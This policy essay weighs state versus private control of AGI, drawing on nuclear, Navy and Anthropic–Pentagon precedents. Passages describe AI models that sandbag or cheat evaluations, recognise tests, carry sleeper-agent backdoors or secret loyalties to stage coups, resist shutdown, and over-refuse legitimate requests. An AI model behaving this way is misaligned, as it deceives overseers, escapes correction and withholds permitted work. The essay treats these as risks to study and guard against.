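Ownership explains little about how well an operator corrects its errors. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority runs nuclear plants under the same regulator as private utilities. The US Navy has operated reactors in considerable secrecy since the 1950s without a known meltdown. One central office has controlled its reactor design and crew training, so a fault reported on one ship can quickly change practice on all the others. A secret project can evidently learn from its mistakes if reports of them reach everyone who operates the same equipment.

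That is a point in favour of a centralised AI project, provided it did not divide its staff into compartments. Private AI companies might find sharing harder than the utilities did, because they compete for the same customers. Most founding members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sold electricity in separate regions, so admitting a mistake to one another lost them few customers, and the institute keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential. The Navy, though, had decades to learn about reactors that changed slowly, and it could turn a faulty one off. A secret AGI project would have much less time, and its staff might all share the same mistaken belief about how their system worked, which is the kind of error outsiders are most useful for catching.

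### When the promoter is also the regulator

Secrecy does more damage when the organisation keeping the secrets also wants the project to succeed. From the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. In the mid-1960s it had experts update an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident. The new estimates were much more alarming, and the commission did not publish them. They came out in 1973, after critics pressed for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

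In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving research and development to one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new regulator no longer had to defend the industry's growth, though Kemeny's commission still found serious faults in it in 1979. A government department that built AGI and judged its safety would be in the same position as the Atomic Energy Commission before the split, but with stronger legal powers to keep unwelcome findings secret.

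### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, combines some of these features in a much milder form. The government tests the hacking ability of AI models with classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An abandoned draft of the order set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026).

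The review is voluntary, but Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to take part. The benchmarks measure only hacking ability, so a model that deceived its developers would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

Officials had 60 days to design the framework for these reviews. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. After officials met technology companies the next day, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost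 ‘open’ models*. These models are presumably less capable than frontier models, but if that is wrong, nobody can recall their published weights.

By September a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read it, but that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". By early November the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on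 AI Testing Framework*. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them. Under this order, it might train the model to do badly, because a low score would keep the model out of the covered category. A realistic hacking test may also contain unfixed software flaws, which publication would reveal to criminals. The choice of tests could show foreign governments what the NSA can do and which systems it worries about. After the attack on Hugging Face, test designers also have to worry about cheating by the models themselves.

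None of this justifies hiding the procedure. Examination boards keep the questions secret until the day of the exam, but they publish the syllabus and the marking rules. The White House could likewise publish when a developer should submit a model, which officials see the results, what they do after a bad result and how a company becomes a trusted partner. A spy would gain little from these details, but outsiders could at least check whether officials had followed their own rules.

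They still could not check the benchmarks. If the NSA set its threshold too high, a dangerous model would go unreviewed, and no outside expert could point out the mistake. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the officials who may have made the mistake decide who can look for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, without outside validation.

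To allow some review within the secrecy, the federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while cleared officials keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The review would take longer, but the federation considers the delay manageable.

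This looks like a clear improvement for private models, because such an assessor has little reason to please the company. It would be a weaker check on a government AGI project. The Department of War already funds several of these centres, so if it also ran the project, they would be judging their sponsor's work.

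## What military aims change

A civilian agency, rather than the military, could run a state AGI project. But American proposals for such a project mostly rest on rivalry with China, so defence officials would probably have a large say in what it built.

In July 2025 the Department of War signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from combat and automated decision-making to logistics and intelligence, according to records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Contracts of that size can hardly change what these companies build first, because they have far more money from other sources. But a project whose only customer was the military would probably give priority to hacking, planning against an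 opponent and working for long periods without instructions. An AI system would need the same abilities to resist people trying to switch it off. Private developers are building these abilities too, so a defence mission would mostly change how much priority they get.

Military aims would also change which requests a model refuses. Some refusals are a nuisance. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department, describes one case. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. Soldiers have better reasons than most users to want a model that obeys at once. But it is probably easier to train a model never to refuse than to train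 it to carry out lawful attacks and refuse unlawful ones, and a department in a hurry might settle for a model that never refuses.

Officials with a military mission would also judge delay differently. A company that postpones a model loses sales, while a general who expects an enemy to get the same weapon thinks of the soldiers who might die. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy whose passage on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". But generals do not want weapons that fail. The Department of War and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude before operational use, without Anthropic's supervision, and most commercial customers do less testing than this.

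Foreign governments would also see a military project differently. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and it expects Beijing to see ties between American developers and their government as an effort to contain China. Beijing would have little reason to doubt that a project run by the Department of War had that aim.

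### The uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

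In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote the existing law. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* says that Anthropic offered to work with the department on making autonomous weapons more reliable, but that the department did not accept. Better models could one day answer his argument about weapons, but they strengthen his argument about surveillance.

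Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would ever have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

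Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the department and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position and that it would go to court. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March and did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

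Negotiations were still going on 4 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying they were "very close". The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to keep supplying models at nominal cost during the changeover. Neither man seems to have thought Anthropic was likely to sabotage the armed forces.

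The department did have a serious argument that an army relying on a supplier's model needs to know it will work in the middle of an operation. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad, which press reports identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Still, voters can remove a president who misuses the army but not a chief executive who obstructs it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the president's agenda, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that the ruling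 ignores the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but a poor reason to forbid contractors to use Claude for unrelated work.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's opinion at length.

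| | Defence procurement law (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | District court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Does the supplier have to be hostile? | Yes, the law concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary | No, the supplier only has to be able to manipulate how the product works |
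| Why the department acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The court cancelled the designation | The designation stands |

Even the ruling in Anthropic's favour left the department free to choose another supplier, as MeriTalk notes.

The appeals ruling has the more worrying implications for alignment. Anthropic argued that it had no back door into Claude. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, that the department cannot use old versions forever, and that the company's good intentions make no difference. Shaping a model's behaviour through training is a large part of alignment, so on this reading of the law, a developer could be labelled a security risk for openly training its model to refuse something the department wants. Judge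 Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the law to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Courts are also more reluctant to intervene during a war. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in Clearinghouse's database of civil rights cases, the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military AI during an active conflict.

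Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, and the designation under the 2018 law still appears to be in force in December.

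Meanwhile the department has largely stopped using Claude. In September, Michael estimated that about 90% of its classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow within the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### The price of refusing

Anthropic told the district court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stood. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. As the plaintiff, Anthropic had reason to estimate its losses generously, and an injunction blocked most of the measures from 26 March. By the autumn, despite the dispute, it was preparing for its stock-market listing. Unlike Anthropic, a small developer that depended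 on defence contracts probably could not have afforded to refuse.

The refusal also achieved less than it might have. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the ban. The Intercept, which obtained the contracts, reported that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for AI "Designed to Rarely Say No". It does not seem to be publicly known whether the department has since used another company's model for either purpose Anthropic ruled out. Still, Anthropic did force the department to defend its demand in public and in two courts. A developer with the only model good enough for the job would have had more bargaining power, but The Cairo Review expects governments to become less willing to accept a refusal once a model is indispensable.

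### Refusal inside a state project

A state project would have no contract to turn down. Officials would decide what the model could do, and an engineer who objected could argue, ask for other work or resign. The law would also give the engineer less protection than it gave Anthropic. The district court ruled for the company partly because the Constitution strongly protects public criticism of the government. But the court also explained that the government may restrict its employees' speech in ways that would be unconstitutional for the general public. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

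Outside support would also be harder to find. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, but they might never have heard of the dispute if it had taken place inside a classified project.

Resignation is a weak check if few people use it. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, but almost all of them stayed after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Work at Los Alamos continued at full speed until the first test in July. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left late in 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. Others objected but stayed, including about 70 who signed Leo Szilard's petition to the president. The war with Japan gave the project another purpose, so it would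 be unfair to say they stayed only because of momentum.

Scientists who leave a private developer can take their skills to a more careful one, or start one, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. If all the American developers merged, those scientists would have nowhere comparable to go.

### How the Navy stopped losing submarines

Military organisations can nevertheless be very safe. On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably burst and let in seawater, which damaged electrical equipment and caused the reactor to shut down. The system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks also failed, probably because ice blocked it. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with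 a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14% of those substandard.

Within two months the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it recover from flooding. The Navy requires documents showing that each part's material, workmanship and tests met the standard. Auditors who do not answer to the submarine programme's manager check the records and the ship. A separate group of engineers decides which designs are technically acceptable, and the manager may choose only among those, even when short of time or money. A submarine may not dive to its full depth without a certificate.

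The Navy told Congress in 2003 that it had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since 1963 it has lost only one at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have a SUBSAFE certificate. This comparison overstates the SUBSAFE programme's effect a little, because losses had already become rarer. The Navy lost three submarines from 1946 to 1963, including Thresher, and even at that lower rate it would have lost about ten more by now.

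SUBSAFE began at the height of the Cold War, so military rivalry does not always override safety. But the Navy started the programme only after 129 people died, and it later postponed Scorpion's full safety work to keep the submarine available for operations. Nobody has established why Scorpion sank, so the postponement may have made no difference.

### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan reached a much less reassuring conclusion about nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared two theories. The first holds that organisations can handle dangerous technology safely if they have enough training, backup systems and commitment to reliability. The second predicts that serious accidents will eventually happen in any system whose parts are closely linked and interact in unforeseen ways. Nuclear weapons seemed to support the first theory, because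 there has never been an accidental nuclear detonation.

Sagan instead found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida, because someone was running a test tape just as a satellite appeared over the horizon.

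Some precautions created new dangers. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack. In 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the radar while carrying four hydrogen bombs. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a war. Sagan also found that officers had reasons to hide or explain away mistakes, and that secrecy made this easier.

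None of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion, which an optimist can take as evidence that the backups worked. Sagan gives more of the credit to luck. The record is consistent with both views, but it does not show that military discipline reliably prevents errors.

The Navy and the nuclear forces belonged to the same military, so something else must explain the difference between their records. A likely reason is that SUBSAFE helps the Navy do its job, since a flooded submarine cannot fight. Nuclear forces had to be ready to launch within minutes but never launch by mistake, and measures that improved readiness often made mistakes more likely. A military AGI that had to carry out any lawful order without hesitation would resemble the nuclear forces more than the submarine fleet.

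### Could an AGI project copy SUBSAFE?

SUBSAFE guards against flooding in submarines, a hazard engineers understand, and they can measure whether a joint is sound. A joint doesn't behave better because someone is inspecting it, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra shows signs of recognising tests. Nobody could currently show, with the kind of evidence SUBSAFE requires, that an AGI would accept correction.

Preventing a containment failure is more like preventing flooding on a submarine, because an inspector can check the safeguards before a dangerous test starts. The inspector can confirm that the network is closed, the monitors are running and the model weights are secure. Such an inspection should have caught the gap in OpenAI's monitoring. Some inspections would still miss new software flaws, but this part of SUBSAFE looks worth copying under either private development or state control.

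Independent certification is possible inside a government, since SUBSAFE's auditors work for the Navy but not for the managers whose submarines they check. A private developer could set up a similar arrangement. Either would need leaders who backed the auditors when their findings were inconvenient. That is easier for an admiral, who can hold back one submarine and send another, than for a president with a single AGI project.

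The authority to stop a project would be the hardest condition to reproduce. Refusing a certificate delays one submarine, but a country could lose its lead over a rival if an official refused to certify its AGI. In the dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth set a three-day deadline, and the appeals court later accepted that he could exclude Claude without a detailed inquiry into how each contractor used it. To hold back a military AGI for several months, an official would need a power that the secretary could not override, and Congress would have to create it before the project had a lead to protect.

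## Who can stop the people in charge

An official with the power to hold back an AGI would be one check on the people running the project. Directors, employees, rival companies, legislators and judges might be others. Such checks help prevent loss of control, and they matter even more for preventing a seizure of power, because there the people running the project are the danger.

A check is an independent veto only if its holder can find out about an action in time, has the power to block it and does not depend on the person they would have to stop. Many checks that seem adequate fail at least one of these tests. A safety engineer who knows about a danger may have no power to halt the work, and a cabinet secretary who has that power could be fired for using it.

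| Who might object | Private developers under light regulation | A centralised project | How AGI would affect the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Can refuse, resign or join a rival | Can refuse or resign, but have no domestic rival to join | Weaker, because AI could do their work |
| Directors or trustees | Can replace the chief executive if they control the board | Exist only if Congress creates an independent board | Weaker if managers control the AI that informs them |
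| Rival developers | Can expose misconduct but cannot block a release | None at home | Weaker if one developer pulls far ahead |
| The president | Can apply pressure but has no general power to block a release | Runs the project | Much stronger if the AI obeys the president |
| Congress | Can pass a law | Can pass a law or refuse money | Weaker if events move faster than legislation |
| Courts | Can hear claims after harm | Can do the same where secrecy allows | Weaker if AI replaces the officials who carry out court orders |

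Adding up the rows would be misleading, because a check can help against one harm and not another. Rival developers cannot stop one another from releasing a dangerous model, and each extra company is one more that might release one. But a group planning a coup would face resistance from rivals whose AI was nearly as good as its own. Merging the companies would remove that resistance along with the extra risk of a dangerous release.

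### How one project concentrates power

Forethought tentatively opposes a single project, mainly because a merger would remove resistance to the people in charge. The merged developer would have more resources than any company it replaced, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to spot misconduct and a reason to expose it. Competition also gives each company a reason to show that its models serve society and not just the company.

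The public would probably also have less access to advanced AI under a single project. Competing companies have to sell good models soon and cheaply or lose customers, whereas a single project could keep its best model to itself. This part of the argument looks weaker than it did in 2024, because Anthropic has since limited access to its Mythos model despite having strong competitors.

A single project would also become more closely tied to the president. The president's time is limited, so the White House can work more closely with one developer than with five. The project would gain resources unrelated to AI, and the government would lose some of the independence it needs to supervise it.

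Congress could try to prevent these problems through the project's design. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. It could also require the project to be open about its capabilities and risk analyses, and forbid it to lobby, advertise or invest in media companies. Forethought objects that these limits would depend on policy, which a government can change, whereas a company that stops offering good products loses customers whatever its managers want. Forethought had seen no plan that convincingly explained what would make a very powerful project keep to its limits.

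Starting with several companies could still lead to something much like a single project, though. If AI automated AI research, the leading company might improve its models so quickly that its rivals no longer mattered. Forethought thinks governments could prevent this, for example by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. But these are rules too, and a government could drop them as easily as the limits on a single project. The difference between relying on competition and relying on policy is therefore smaller than Forethought suggests, at least once one company is far ahead.

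Forethought's judgement also depends on how likely it thinks the other harms are. It puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledges that many people's estimates are higher. Someone who put it at 50% could agree with everything Forethought believes about power and still prefer a single project, provided they believed a merger would make loss of control much less likely.

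### Secret loyalties and other routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how a small group could seize power without the many willing helpers that coups have always needed. Most directly, a head of government or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. A few people could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons development until they are strong enough to take over.

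The remaining route is a secret loyalty, where a model covertly serves one person or group while appearing to serve its users. Someone who controls training could reward the model for helping them in particular circumstances and behaving normally otherwise. The model would pass its tests, the army might buy it, and nobody else would know about the loyalty until the model acted on it. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a model with a secret loyalty could also pass it on to them.

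Researchers have built harmless test models with hidden behaviors or aims. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

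Forethought argues that a single project could more easily hide a secret loyalty because fewer independent experts could expose it. But a company testing a rival's released model has the same limited access as the fourth team, and will expose little unless it gets much deeper access or hires somebody who knows about the loyalty. Rivals may be more valuable as alternative suppliers. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that one disloyal model would not control everything. If US developers merged into a single project, the government would have no second domestic provider to buy from.

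A company's chief executive has no army, so would need a secret loyalty in somebody else's AI systems or a huge lead in capability to stage a coup. A president already commands an army and would mainly need to replace the people in it who might refuse orders. State control would put the AI under the president as well. Private development allows more people to attempt a coup, since every developer has a chief executive, but it also gives the president and the executives reasons to stop one another.

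A successful coup would also make loss of control over the AI more likely. The usurper would have removed many of the people who could notice that the AI had stopped obeying, and could hardly switch it off without giving up power.

### Who controls Anthropic

The White House accord relies on independent directors to make sure a company acts on safety problems. Anthropic has gone further in designing checks on its own leaders, which it described in detail when it filed for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026.

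Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will hold the other through a joint company, and it will carry 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

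People who buy ordinary shares will therefore have almost no influence. They would matter mainly if the founders fell out, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share of the vote disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2026).

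If the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to release a dangerous model, the directors whom the trust elects could in principle outvote or replace him. The trustees themselves could not intervene, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy under the filing (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can mostly only choose directors and give advice, though they do receive advance notice of some decisions, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model to somebody else.

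That last detail comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong that describes the arrangements before the listing. On 7 October the board had seven seats, four of which belonged to the trust, but one of those four had been empty since May. The six sitting directors could split three to three, and the chief executive breaks ties. The trust was entitled to a majority but did not hold one at that point, because it had not filled its own seat.

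Anthropic's oversight is also weak on independence. The trustees elect their own successors and have careers elsewhere. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. But because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, so she helps nominate the directors who are supposed to supervise her and her brother, the chief executive.

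It is also unclear how secure the trust's power is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Before the listing, loops found nothing in the company's certificate that let shareholders do this, but presumed that the trust could be dissolved under its own agreement, which was not public. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can stop the founders only when a good part of the staff agrees with it.

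In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The staff won because OpenAI was worth little without them. If a company's AI could do its employees' work, a revolt would be less of a threat, whichever side the employees took, and whoever controlled the model would gain the advantage.

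Anthropic's structure restrains investors much more than founders. That is useful if the founders want to pause and shareholders do not, but it would be much less useful if the founders acted recklessly, because restraining them from inside the company would depend almost entirely on a trust that has never publicly opposed them. The government could still act from outside the company.

### Elections, courts and public budgets

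The simplest argument for putting a government in charge is that nobody elected Dario Amodei or Sam Altman. Voters can remove a president, Congress can investigate and withhold money, and judges can order officials to stop. A company's leaders answer to the public only indirectly. Belfield ranks a national project above a private one for legitimacy, safety and security, but considers it more prone to misuse because it would concentrate power and its leaders could use it to undermine democracy. This ranking is his judgement and is not based on measurements.

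The argument is much weaker for a classified programme, because voters cannot judge a president on a project they have not heard of. Even if they knew about it, the next election could come too late. In Gan's model of the domestic race, the dangerous period lasts less than two and a half years, so it could begin and end within one president's term.

The Manhattan Project shows how little a legislature may know. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until after Franklin Roosevelt died. In 1943, as a senator investigating wasteful war spending, Truman had asked about the project's plant at Hanford, but the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Belfield adds that the government kept much of the project's money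 in an account that Congress did not know about.

Congress has better access to secret programmes today. It set up permanent intelligence committees in the 1970s, and the law requires the Pentagon to report on its most restricted programmes. But for the most sensitive of these, the defence secretary may limit the details to the chair and senior opposition member of each defence committee. If an AGI project were handled this way, those few legislators would have to judge it with little outside help, and they could not warn the public without breaking secrecy.

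Congress's control over funding is probably the strongest check. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, which officials could hide in a wartime budget. Belfield expects a frontier AI project to need hundreds of billions, and no president could get that much from Congress without legislators asking what it was for. Congress could lose this check if it let the project sell its services and keep the proceeds, because a project that funds itself doesn't need to request money every year. This makes Forethought's suggestion of restricting a project's right to make money more important than it sounds.

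Courts can rule only on cases that reach them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to one NSA surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that it had affected them. That June the contractor Edward Snowden illegally leaked documents about another, which collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A secret court that heard only the government's side had repeatedly approved that programme, and the congressional intelligence committees had known about it for years and let it continue. It was not debated openly until the leak, which also allowed opponents to prove that it covered them. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful.

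Even a clear court ruling has no effect unless officials carry it out. If a president replaced those officials with AI systems that put the president's orders above the law, court rulings could go unenforced.

An open government project, with a published budget and ordinary court cases, would keep much more of the legitimacy its supporters have in mind. Legitimacy is a good argument for letting the public decide whether anyone may release an AGI, but that doesn't require officials to run the project. Legislators could instead create a blocking power with judicial review, like the one in the stalled Senate bill.

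### A company and a government that must both agree

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to keep this separation in his Open Global Investment model. Private companies would build AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host government could block dangerous training or products, and a company could decline to build or sell whatever it considered harmful. Development would therefore need the consent of both, whereas a state project needs only the government's approval. The government would also promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom describes the model as basically the status quo and offers it for comparison with other options, without great confidence that it is best.

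The US government has no general power to block a release, though, so its part of the arrangement is mostly missing. To illustrate with invented numbers how much difference it could make, suppose that any company or government wrongly approves a dangerous model one time in five, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Who decides | Chance that somebody releases a dangerous model |
|---|---|
| Five companies, each for itself | 67% |
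| One government project | 20% |
| Five companies, with a government that judges each model separately | 18% |
| One company and a government, which must both agree | 4% |

Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. On these assumptions, a single company is much safer against a mistaken release, and five companies with a government veto are about as safe as a state project. Several companies still protect better against a coup, since one group would find it harder to capture them all. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because a company and a government that both fear losing to China will tend to make the same mistake at the same time. This would bring the last figure closer to 20%.

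The main objection to the model is that the government could take away the company's veto whenever it mattered. Bostrom concedes that an AGI company with enormous profits would be a tempting target, and that the government already controls defence contractors closely without owning them. He replies that wide ownership would protect the company, because powerful people in many countries would lose money if the government seized it. The company could also place data centres abroad, and the governments there could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises.

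Investors will defend the company's profits, but they may not care about its right to refuse government demands. A government could dictate what the model did without costing shareholders any money. Selling shares to the world doesn't necessarily spread control either. Bostrom would ideally distribute votes widely, but he points out that a few people control Alphabet and Meta although anyone can buy their stock. Anthropic's listing will offer investors a share of the profits but hardly any say. Foreign data centres would be a more serious obstacle to a takeover, but they would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

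Bostrom expects that if AI improved very quickly, new regulations would come too late, and somebody would have to make decisions case by case. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials working inside the company, a joint oversight board or, at the extreme, a public-private partnership. Any of these would help the government use its veto in time. But officials who spend every day helping a company succeed may become less willing to stop it, and a president and a chief executive who had become allies would no longer check each other.

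### An American project with allied partners

Belfield proposes an allied partnership under state control, with added checks meant to come from abroad. He considers letting the partners decide by consensus, by majority or by votes weighted by contribution, but all of these could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He therefore expects the United States to decide after notifying and consulting its allies, who could object or withdraw.

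An ally that threatened to leave the partnership would have some influence because the United States cannot make the most advanced chips alone. It depends on the Dutch company ASML for manufacturing equipment, on TSMC in Taiwan for production, and on suppliers in Japan and South Korea. The partnership would need a new generation of chips every year or two, so an ally that left could slow the next model but could not affect the current one.

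One obvious objection is that this does not give the allies a veto. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and Belfield himself doubts that the allies could credibly threaten to set up a rival project. He replies that Washington would still have to keep most partners reasonably content, and that a shared project has to produce and share evidence. Partners would have to know when a large training run was due and how much computing power it would use, so no single leader could easily start one in secret. That would be an improvement on the Manhattan Project, even if the allies could only protest at what they learned.

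More partners also mean more potential spies. Belfield would keep the data centres in the United States under American security, as with other sensitive projects that the allies share. But this weakens an ally's threat to withdraw, because it would have to leave the chips and the weights behind. One of Belfield's options would help by letting licensed organisations in each country hold a copy of the finished model. Every partner would then have capable AI of its own, but there would be more copies to guard.

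Absorbing the private projects would remove domestic rivals just as a national merger would. Belfield admits that this concentrates power but argues that rising costs are doing so anyway, since by 2024 only four or five large technology companies and their partners could work at the frontier. For preventing a coup, though, four or five developers are still much better than one.

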